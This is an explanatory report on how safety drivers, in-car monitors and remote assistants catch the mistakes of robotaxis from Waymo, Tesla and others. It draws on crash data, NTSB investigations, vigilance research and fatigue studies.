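A successful takeover leaves only a record that someone braked or turned the wheel, so engineers must estimate what the car would have done otherwise to know whether the takeover mattered. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports such estimates for Waymo's cars around Phoenix, Arizona. It covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020.

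For each disengagement, they simulated the next few seconds as if the driving software had stayed in control. They used the version that had been running in the car at the time and gave it the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data. If the simulated car crossed another road user's recorded path, they had to ask whether that person would have behaved differently.

Suppose the software starts braking for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross and keeps the car moving. The driver behind has no reason to slow down. If a simulation lets the software go on braking while the car behind follows its recorded path, the car behind would appear to hit the automated one, although a real driver would probably have braked too. Waymo therefore replaced the recorded path with one from a model of how people react to sudden hazards, including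 their response time and the limits of braking and steering. If the vehicles still touched, Waymo counted a simulated contact.

The paper reports 47 contacts, of which 18 were actual and 29 simulated. Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts, but the paper counts two of them as simulated because the simulation suggested they would have been somewhat worse without the safety driver. One of the 20 happened with nobody at the wheel, so cars with safety drivers had 19 real contacts. The simulation suggests that these cars would have had 46 if nobody had taken over. By this estimate, safety drivers prevented 27 of the 46 contacts, or 59%.

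None of the 47 would have been expected to cause severe injuries, though eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. Five of those eight were simulated. In one, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. In four less serious cases, another driver tried to pass on the right as the Waymo slowed to turn right. The safety driver took over, but in the simulation the software made the turn and the cars collided.

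Other people's mistakes contributed to nearly all the contacts, so safety drivers were often protecting the car from bad driving that the software had not avoided. In at least 13 of the 19 real contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, and the safety driver could have done little to prevent it.

Safety drivers prevented 27 contacts in 6.1 million miles, or one per 226,000 miles, a distance the average American driver would take more than 18 years to cover. A safety driver can therefore work for a long time without preventing a collision, and that kind of experience encourages complacency. Disengagements were much more frequent. Fewer than one in a thousand led to a simulated contact, which implies more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average. Most had nothing to do with safety. Taking the wheel that often may help people stay alert, but the paper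 does not test this.

The estimate depends heavily on the simulator. Waymo used its own models, and each produced a single response to a given situation, whereas real drivers vary. Some simulated collisions might not have happened because the other person would have swerved, and some situations that looked harmless in the simulation might have ended in a crash if that person had been distracted. Waymo also had an interest in the result, although a high number of prevented contacts reflects better on its safety drivers than on its software.

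Taking over can also cause a crash. In one of 37 earlier incidents that the NTSB found in Uber's records, a safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Waymo's count of real contacts would include any such crashes during the period it covers, so the comparison between 19 and 46 accounts for them.

Schwall and colleagues expected Waymo's safety drivers to avoid collisions better than ordinary motorists, because watching was their only task. But the NTSB concluded from the research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. How companies chose and supervised their drivers may partly explain the difference. Waymo chose people with good driving records, taught them defensive driving, restricted their use of handheld devices and monitored them continually for drowsiness. Uber also trained its staff and banned phones, but it seldom checked whether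 they obeyed.

Both companies put safety drivers on roads in the Phoenix area within about two years of each other, and a crash could have hurt either company's drivers. The contrast suggests that an employer can influence drivers' attention a good deal without changing the physical risk. This evidence is limited because the companies used different software and one fatal crash cannot establish a difference in rates. Waymo's analysis also does not compare safety drivers with remote overseers, so it cannot show whether the view from inside the vehicle, access to the brakes or personal danger helped the drivers most.

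In 2020, Waymo used such simulations to help decide when its cars were ready to drive without anyone aboard. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), it compared the estimated collision rates with those of human drivers. Once nobody is at the wheel, the company can count real collisions instead. A later simulation study, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, compares the software with a model of an unimpaired human who is already looking at the hazard. This comparison helps judge the software but does not update the estimate of how many mistakes safety drivers catch.

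### Looking at the hazard without acting

The safety driver in Tempe was looking away, but people can also look straight at a hazard and fail to respond. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on this problem with 106 drivers on a test track. The drivers supervised a car with highly reliable automation as it followed another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the drivers had to avoid.

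The researchers reminded drivers to supervise and told them explicitly what the system could not do and what they were responsible for. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it.

Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected the car to do and what it did. The drivers saw the object but did not understand in time that they needed to act. Their misplaced trust differs from the inattention in Tempe, though both can follow from a long period of reliable automation. Gaze monitoring would help with inattention, but it would have recorded these drivers as attentive until impact.

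The 28% is not an estimate of how often safety drivers fail in traffic, because the researchers staged a surprise at the end of a faultless half-hour, and some drivers may have thought a rubbish bag was not worth braking for. Participants may also have assumed that nobody would let them get seriously hurt on a test track, so the experiment is a weak test of whether danger improves performance. It does show that a direct view and immediate access to the controls are not enough to ensure that overseers catch the vehicle's mistakes.

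*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found a similar gap between seeing a hazard and acting on it. In a driving simulator, it compared manual driving with Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching. With the automation on, people began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision. There was little sign that they noticed hazards later. Only one type of pedestrian event showed a significant difference in when people first looked, and the researchers suspected this was due to chance. Nobody was in physical danger and everyone had the same view, so the delay came from supervising the car instead of driving it.

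Victor and colleagues mainly recommend changing the design. The automation should either not rely on the driver or make unmistakably clear that it only assists and needs an active driver. The first option removes the overseer's job. The second is awkward for a company testing a car meant to drive itself, because the safety driver has to leave the car in control for hours and still be ready to distrust it within a second or two. Explaining the system's limits is probably not enough, since the participants had received such explanations.

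### Safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's safety monitors rode in the front passenger seat with a kill switch, although Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a monitor as behind the wheel in two crashes.

Companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Tesla kept its crash descriptions confidential until releasing them in May 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026), published on a trade site sympathetic to Tesla, reproduces all 17 reports from that period. A monitor was aboard in every case.

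In eight of the crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla. The Tesla was stationary in six of these, so a kill switch would have been no use to the monitor. In one of the other two, an SUV hit the Tesla from behind as it moved forward at 2 mph. The monitor, who had no practical way to prevent the crash, reported minor pain and sought a medical evaluation.

The software was driving in seven more collisions. One car backed into a wooden pole at 1 mph, another hit a kerb while parking, and others scraped a parked tow truck at 4 mph, ran into a metal chain at a car park entrance and clipped a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street. A sixth punctured a tyre and then touched a kerb, and the seventh hit a dog that ran into its path. An alert monitor with a stop switch might have prevented several of the slow collisions, but only if they judged the gap correctly. The tow truck touched the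 car's left mirror, on the far side from the passenger seat. The car that hit the dog was travelling at 27 mph and was already slowing and steering away, so the switch might not have helped.

In the remaining two crashes, the monitor had asked for help and a remote driver took over, according to Electrek (2026). The remote drivers hit a fence at 8 mph and a construction barricade at 9 mph. The monitor did not prevent either crash, and it is unclear from the published descriptions whether they tried.

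These reports cover only the occasions when oversight failed or could not have helped. If a monitor stopped a car just before it hit something, there was no crash to report. Electrek pointed out in 2025 that there were no figures on how often this happened. The 17 crashes therefore cannot show what share of the software's mistakes the monitors caught.

### Why the crash rate is hard to compare

Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's figure for the average American driver, one minor collision every 229,000 miles. With only 14 crashes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Even one per 105,000 looks worse than the human figure, but the two figures may not count the same kinds of crash.

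Tesla's reports include bumps at walking pace that most motorists would never report to the police. Schwall and colleagues cite a federal estimate that police learn of only about 40% of crashes that damage property but injure nobody, and that estimate excludes contacts that cause no damage. Comparing Tesla's count with police-reported crashes therefore makes the robotaxis look worse than they are.

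The presence of a monitor has the opposite effect. The rate with someone aboard depends on both the software and the person:

crashes per mile with a monitor = crashes per mile without one × (1 − share the monitor prevents) + crashes per mile the monitor causes

The federal reports give the number of crashes but not the share that monitors prevented. Electrek therefore argued in March 2026 that the software alone must be worse than its record suggests. If Tesla's monitors had prevented 59% of crashes, as Waymo's safety drivers did in simulation, and caused none, the software alone would have crashed about once every 24,000 miles. The true share could be much lower, because a person with only a stop switch can prevent fewer kinds of crash than one with a steering wheel.

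A fleet with nobody aboard has no onboard monitors to prevent crashes, although remote staff may still help its cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026, during which the fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles. It counted only crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and most of Tesla's 17 did neither. A fair comparison would count the same types of crash on similar roads and add those that Tesla's monitors prevented.

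Tesla removed monitors during 2026, but the effect on safety is hard to isolate because the company also introduced a new vehicle and expanded beyond Austin, either of which could have raised the crash rate. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of the fully autonomous Cybercab service. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, reports that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have recently risen faster than its mileage, as one would expect if monitors had been catching mistakes. Tesla could give a clearer answer by publishing every occasion on which a monitor used the switch and simulating what the car would otherwise have done.

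## How well do remote overseers of driverless cars catch mistakes?

When a robotaxi has no employee on board, only people elsewhere can correct the software's mistakes. At most companies, these people respond to requests for help from the cars and do not watch the road. No company publishes how often their responses are right, and most of the evidence comes from individual incidents and from what companies have told regulators and politicians.

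### From a car's question to its next move

The letters that seven companies sent to Senator Markey in early 2026 describe broadly similar procedures. A mistake can get in at every step.

1. The software notices that it is unsure. If it is wrong but confident, it asks nothing or does not wait for the answer. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a robotaxi company that later shut down, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that the car alerted its remote centre but misjudged what had happened. It pulled over without waiting for a reply and dragged the pedestrian along underneath.
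2. The car sends a question with pictures and data. According to Zoox's letter, its staff can see what the software detects and what it intends to do. Motional's cars stop and send a proposed plan. A plan that looks sensible may tempt a busy person to approve it without checking what the software has missed.
3. The company's system assigns the request to someone. At Waymo, the median delay in one direction is 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad, which matters little when the whole exchange takes seconds. The wait can be much longer if everyone is busy.
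4. The person answers the question, approves the plan or suggests a path, and may misread the scene.
5. The software decides whether to act on the answer. Waymo has published a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.

The check in the last step works well for some mistakes and badly for others. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. It is much harder for the car to reject a wrong answer about something its software could not work out. If the software cannot make out the colour of a traffic light and a person wrongly replies that it is green, there may be nothing on the road to contradict them. In the San Francisco red-light case in January 2024, a moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the Waymo car, according to Koopman. No injuries were reported.

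Remote assistance is not meant to prevent imminent collisions, according to Waymo's letter. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old ran into the road between stopped vehicles, and an empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. A safety driver could have tried to brake or swerve, although the software may well have reacted as fast as a person could.

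### The school bus in Austin

Eleven days earlier, another agent at the same Michigan site had made a mistake that a car acted on, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop.

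An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, and the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

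The software had correctly stopped the car and sent a query about the right thing, but the remote overseer's answer led it into a mistake. A safety driver would have seen the bus through the windscreen but might still have passed it. The people in the five other cars that passed the bus illegally presumably saw it too, and they may have missed or ignored its signals.

The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered no. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus or looked at it too quickly. Senator Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or had received an outdated picture over a slow connection, but neither seems likely. The agent worked in Michigan, while the Waymo staff who may hold only a foreign licence work overseas. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered, because the car was standing still and the stop arms were still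 out when it left.

Remote assistants probably do not explain all of Waymo's incidents with school buses. Austin's school district had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year, and in December Waymo had announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on 25 March. The NTSB's preliminary report describes a remote assistant's answer only in the 12 January case, so the software may have made the other mistakes by itself.

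### Collisions with a remote driver in control

Remote staff at Tesla can also take over the driving, and their mistakes then directly affect how the car moves. Tesla's federal filings describe three collisions in which remote staff had taken over. Two are the Austin crashes already mentioned, into a fence at 8 mph in July 2025 and a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026. The third happened in Houston in May 2026. According to the filing, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. While a remote operator was getting it out, it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

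The damage was minor each time. In the fence crash, the safety monitor who had asked for help suffered minor injuries, according to the press report *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. The remote driver, who had made the mistake, was not in the car and could not be hurt.

These cases cannot be used to work out a crash rate because Tesla does not disclose how often its staff drive remotely. Successful remote rescues, like successful stops by safety monitors, leave no crash report, so every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. Remote drivers also take over in situations the software could not handle, such as dead ends and roadworks, so comparing them with people on an ordinary drive would be unfair. A driver in the car would probably have felt the kerb in the first crash and might have got out to inspect the slope in the third.

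The federal data also make these crashes hard to find. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the record for the barricade collision, lists the driver or operator type as "None", although the description underneath states that a teleoperator had taken control. The Houston filing was the first of Tesla's 22 to name a remote operator in that field. A search by operator type would therefore find only one of the three crashes. The next month's filings contained no new crashes of this kind. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) counts two incidents, and in both a human driver hit a stationary Tesla.

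Waymo avoids this kind of crash by not letting its remote staff drive. It has built a tool that would let a specially trained agent move a stranded car off a fast road at 2 mph, but it told Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Seventy people and three thousand cars

In February 2026 Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines. Senator Markey called this "completely unacceptable", according to the transport newsletter Changing Lanes. Waymo wrote in a letter later that month that about half of its remote agents are there. The whole team that deals with collisions and the police is in the United States.

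Waymo has roughly 70 agents on duty for its 3,000 cars. They answer questions and do not watch the cars, so whether that is enough agents depends on how many questions arrive and how long each takes to answer. Waymo publishes neither figure, but an example with invented ones shows why the same ratio of agents to cars can be harmless on most days and cause trouble on others.

Suppose an agent needs 30 seconds per question. Seventy agents can then answer 140 questions a minute, which allows each of the 3,000 cars to ask one about every 21 minutes. Now suppose that something confuses 1,000 cars in one city, so that each has a new question after every five minutes of driving. A waiting car asks nothing more, so the queue does not grow forever. Once all the agents are busy, it settles at

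time until an answer = number of cars ÷ answers per minute − driving time between questions

If all 70 agents could help this city, each car would wait 1,000 ÷ 140 − 5, or about two minutes. If half of them were busy with other cities, the wait would more than quadruple to 1,000 ÷ 70 − 5, or more than nine minutes.

Better software may make such surges harder to handle. Waymo reports that its cars now send remote staff fewer questions per mile and that it will adjust its staffing to match. At Motional, the share of remote interactions caused by unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now. If companies hire only for ordinary days, each such improvement leaves them with fewer people per car when many cars run into the same problem. To manage this, Zoox tracks how busy its staff are in real time and, if necessary, calls in more of them or reduces the number of robotaxis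 available.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation blacked out a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests for human confirmation. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They then wait for the answer, according to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but from about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed down, leaving cars standing still in traffic that was already bad.

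Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could usually handle them. But the same uncertainty arose in many cars at once, and Waymo blames the resulting backlog of requests. Lost connections may also have contributed, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks.

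The stalled cars also got in the way of emergency services. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all. San Francisco's filing to the commission mentions three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" of obstruction but would not say publicly how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

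Both management and the cars' software seem to have been at fault, although Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. Staffing and planning were clearly inadequate, but the software created the demand by sending confirmation requests so often. Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour told city supervisors that the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals had contributed, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

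Hiring more assistants might not have cleared the streets either. A legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone has to decide which car moves first in a jam like that, and an assistant who handles one car's request at a time may not see the whole jam. CPUC staff later asked Waymo for more information, and in May 2026 Waymo submitted details of how it protects riders during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

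With a safety driver in every car, there would have been no queue, because each driver would have had only one car to deal with. Each would have looked at the junction and driven on when it was clear. They would have had this advantage whether or not they were in any danger themselves.

### Is the advice safety-critical?

The companies argue that their assistants can do little harm because the software steers and brakes, checks each suggestion against what its sensors currently detect, and can stop safely if nobody replies. On this view, a remote assistant can give the software information it lacks but cannot make it drive into something, so even a careless assistant would be much less dangerous than a careless remote driver.

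The companies can also point to some outside support and a fairly clean record. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed industry guidance on remote assistance. Motional says its agents have never contributed to a crash or near miss. Changing Lanes argues that remote assistance is neither new nor particularly interesting to anyone who has paid attention.

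Koopman argues that companies should ask whether a remote assistant's decision can hurt someone, not whether the assistant has a steering wheel. Depending on the company, an assistant might decide whether a shape in the road is a person or a trick of the light, whether the car may enter the oncoming lane, or whether it may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman counts judgements about red lights and stopped school buses as parts of the driving task.

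According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks the San Francisco power cut showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

The companies' argument is much more convincing about the safety of a missing reply than of a wrong one. If nobody replies, the car can stay where it is, which is usually safe for the people around it, although the power cut showed that a stopped car can still block a fire engine. A wrong reply can set the car moving. In Austin, a wrong reply removed the car's only apparent reason to wait, and because nothing was in its way, the sensors did not stop it.

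Some of the companies' own statements also fit badly with the word "advice". May Mobility wrote in its letter that its assistants can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, so their approval lifts a restriction, even though the software must still validate the manoeuvre. Waymo told Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of questions before a person answers. But it told California's regulator that cars which ask about a dark traffic signal wait for the reply, which makes the reply more like permission than advice.

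TÜV SÜD's audit examined training and procedures and checked whether the agents' tasks met an industry consortium's definition of remote assistance. Waymo does not report in its letter that the auditors measured how often agents were wrong, so the audit does not establish how well the agents catch mistakes.

Koopman is therefore right that assistants have a safety role, but it could still be a small one. Its size depends on four quantities:

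wrong moves per mile = requests per mile × share that a person answers before the software does × share of those answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers the car acts on

All seven companies refused to disclose the first, and none of their letters includes a number for any of the others. Some of the companies must have part of the data, since Waymo measures whether its agents' answers are correct and Tesla audits a selection of remote sessions every week. If the product is tiny, publishing it would support the companies' case far better than explaining again who is in control.

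### What the crash rate leaves out

Waymo's driverless cars have a good crash record. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared them with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research organisation. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where the software was not driving, they had 736 crashes of automated vehicles from several companies.

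Many of these were minor bumps, which also distort comparisons for Tesla. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

Over about 50 million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people driving in the same areas. Both figures exclude motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a plausible range of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two such crashes there.

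Deciding which crashes people would have reported is subjective, though counting the "maybe" cases against Waymo made the estimate more conservative. Waymo's cars may also have driven on easier streets. Nearly half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, but about half of its cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The results apply only to Waymo, since other companies do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

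The study gives good evidence that a fleet with nobody at the wheel can crash less often than human drivers. The drivers in the comparison could all have been hurt in their own crashes, yet they crashed about three times as often per mile. Good software can evidently make up for the absence of whatever extra care personal danger produces. However, the study measured the combined performance of the cars and their remote staff, so it does not show that remote overseers are as careful as overseers on board.

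Remote staff probably had little influence on most of these crashes. Waymo's car was standing still before 28 of the 64 crashes, and the researchers thought the car was or might have been the main contributor in only 10. Crash rates also leave out the clearest failures of remote assistance. The car that passed the school bus hit nothing, and the cars that stalled in the power cut caused problems by blocking the road.

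The federal data don't show whether remote oversight affects how serious crashes are. Every crash Teoh and colleagues assessed that had a remote operator or assistant on record involved a Cruise car, and every crash with no operator on record involved a Waymo, although Waymo uses remote assistants too. They judged 37% of the Cruise crashes serious enough that someone might have called the police, compared with 17% of the Waymo crashes, but the difference could come from the two companies' software, roads or reporting habits. The database also uses the same label for remote driving and remote assistance, which Teoh and colleagues recommend separating.

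Comparing Waymo's cars with and without a safety driver would be more useful. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 25 of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes happened under supervision. But Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate from those 25 crashes.

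## What do boredom, fatigue and workload do to each kind of overseer?

An overseer who is alert at the start of a shift may be much less alert an hour later. British researchers began studying this problem during the Second World War, because radar operators searching for submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task and published the results in 1948. People watched a clock hand that jumped forward once a second and had to respond whenever it made a double jump. The double jumps came at irregular intervals, 12 times every half hour, for two hours.

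People doing Mackworth's task missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and a little over 25% in each later half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement. Performance did not decline when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, and a telephone call urging people to do better restored their performance for a while.

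Overseers of good software have far fewer events to detect than Mackworth's subjects did. Waymo's safety drivers around Phoenix may have driven for hours between takeovers, and very few of those takeovers prevented a collision. But there is much more to see on a road than on a clock face, so Mackworth's percentages do not apply directly to driving.

### Three explanations for the decline

One explanation is that watching is hard work. People rate vigilance tasks as demanding and stressful, and on this view the tasks use up their attention faster than it recovers. Another is that the task is too dull to hold people's attention, so their minds wander. The telephone call fits the second explanation better because it didn't give anyone a rest.

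A third possibility is that people respond sensibly to how rare the events are. Someone who has practised with frequent signals starts the watch expecting many more. As few arrive, they demand better evidence before they act. The evidence they should demand follows from weighing the two possible mistakes:

strength of evidence needed = odds against a real fault × (cost of a needless intervention ÷ cost of a miss)

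Suppose missing a real fault does 20 times as much harm as intervening needlessly. If one odd-looking moment in 100 is a real fault, an overseer should intervene when what they see is at least 99 ÷ 20, or about 5, times more likely with a real fault than without one. If only one in 1,000 is real, the threshold rises to about 50 times. The overseer will then miss a larger share of real faults without being tired or careless.

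The explanations predict different mistakes. People who have become more cautious should miss more signals but also raise fewer false alarms, while people whose attention is failing should get worse at telling signals from non-signals. Researchers have found both patterns. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that people get worse at telling signals from non-signals mainly when events come quickly and they must compare each one with something held in memory.

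Personal danger would affect overseers differently depending on why their attention lapses. It makes a miss worse, and if it made a miss twice as bad, a rational overseer would need only half as much evidence to act. It might also reduce boredom. But if the overseer's attention is exhausted, fear could add to the strain.

### Sleepiness, boredom and overload

Overseers can also perform badly because they are sleepy, rather than because their watch has been long. Sleepiness depends on how long someone has been awake, how well they last slept and the time of day. Only sleep removes it, though a break or coffee may hide it for a while. Boredom comes from having too little to do and can affect a well-rested person at ten in the morning. Extra tasks or a shorter watch can relieve it. Overload means having more to do than one person can manage, so the remedy is fewer vehicles, more colleagues or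 simpler screens.

A remedy for one of these problems can cause another. Giving a remote overseer more vehicles to watch may relieve boredom but lead to overload, and it doesn't make up for lost sleep. Boredom can also expose sleepiness that activity had been hiding. Hobbs warns that a comfortable, unstimulating control room can do this, and a quiet car on an empty motorway presumably can too.

Fatigue can set in quickly when people have nothing to do. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) studied 20 people in a large moving simulator at Ford. The researchers relied on monotony, not sleep deprivation, to tire them. Based on earlier experiments, they expected signs of fatigue after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving with no other task. They ran the sessions in the afternoon, when many people are drowsy anyway, so monotony may not have been the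 only thing tiring the participants.

Freeing drivers from watching the road does not prevent fatigue and underload. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) recorded brain activity on a test track. As the title indicates, both were more pronounced at Level 3, where drivers may stop watching the road but must take over when prompted. A remote assistant also waits for a request, but has not sat through the drive beforehand.

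### How Waymo tries to keep safety drivers awake

A safety driver watches one car for hours, and the better the software, the less the driver has to do. The car's motion and the changing traffic provide some stimulation, but not always enough. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk* (2022) recounts that about a decade earlier, Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, told volunteers testing its cars to pay attention, but they often became distracted or showed signs of fatigue. The company concluded that it would be safest to build cars that needed no human intervention, though it still needed people in the driver's seat to test them.

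*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) sets out how the company aims to prevent, monitor and mitigate fatigue during road tests. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022), safety drivers learn to recognise fatigue and regularly rate their own alertness in an online survey. If they report being very tired, a supervisor can give them a break, some physical activity or different work for the day. Waymo says it does not use the surveys to judge performance, which matters because people are unlikely to report sleepiness if they might lose their job for it.

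A monitoring system also watches the driver. When it detects fatigue, it can sound a tone, vibrate the seat, flash a light and send live video to human reviewers elsewhere, so an on-board overseer may also have remote overseers. During monotonous stretches, the driver or a computer can start a small mental task, such as a question about the weather or the road, answered by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

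Scheduling and time off help with sleepiness, while the button tasks help with boredom and test whether the person is still responding. Waymo recommends extra tasks based on more than ten years of road operations, but CleanTechnica gives no figures for how much the tasks reduce missed hazards. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2025) examines whether conversation with a language model can counter the fatigue of having too little to do in an automated car.

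Waymo adapts the schedule to the driver instead of following a fixed pattern. It considers both the length of shifts and the breaks within them, because tiredness can build up over several days as well as during a single drive. A company under pressure to cover more miles may be tempted to overwork its operators. *Fired Tesla Manager Says Full Self-Driving Cars Were 'Rolling Hazards'* (Campbell, 2026) describes a lawsuit that accuses Tesla of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis. This is an allegation by a dismissed employee, but a fatigue programme cannot fix overextension if there are too few operators to relieve one another.

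### Boredom among drone pilots

People who remotely monitor a single machine have much the same task as a safety driver, but with less to stimulate them. Hobbs describes a 2006 study by Thompson and colleagues that found a lot of boredom, low mood and chronic fatigue among US Air Force pilots of the Predator drone. The researchers thought the control station contributed heavily to the boredom.

The chronic fatigue is harder to attribute to remote work because the military crews in this research had rotating shifts, which disturb sleep in any workplace. The study shows that a job without physical danger can be exhausting, but not that the same pilots would have been less tired on board.

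Remote work could reduce night shifts. Hobbs suggests that a pilot could pass an aircraft to a colleague in a time zone where it is daytime, which a crew on board cannot do. Other remedies include letting pilots stand up and installing devices like those in locomotive cabs that check whether the driver is still responding. Managers who try to prevent distraction by banning visitors or removing windows may make boredom worse, because pilots then have even less to keep them awake.

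### Too many requests, or too few

A remote assistant's workload depends on how often requests arrive and how difficult they are. DLR researchers in Germany tested how greater mental load affects assistants. *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance* (2025) describes their study of 37 people aged 22 to 31, all with the technical qualifications that German law requires for the job. They sat in front of seven screens and resolved three simulated problems, for example by approving a manoeuvre or setting a path.

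To increase the load, the researchers played a spoken digit every five seconds. Participants had to say whether it matched the previous digit or, in the harder version, the one before that. With this extra task, they were worse at helping the vehicles.

The researchers also looked for physical signs of overload. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, was higher with either version of the digit task than without it. Pupils were wider in the harder version than in the other two conditions. Heart rate did not differ significantly. A computer model using skin conductance and pupil size correctly identified which of the three conditions a new person was in 58% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

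When the model only classified whether there was any extra load, it was right 77% of the time. Always predicting extra load would have been right 67% of the time, because two of the three conditions involved it. An employer could hardly rely on such a system to decide who needs a break. Blinking and eyelid opening, which are signs of fatigue, did not differ significantly between conditions. The extra task ran in blocks of three minutes, so the experiment was too short to show how a whole shift affects people.

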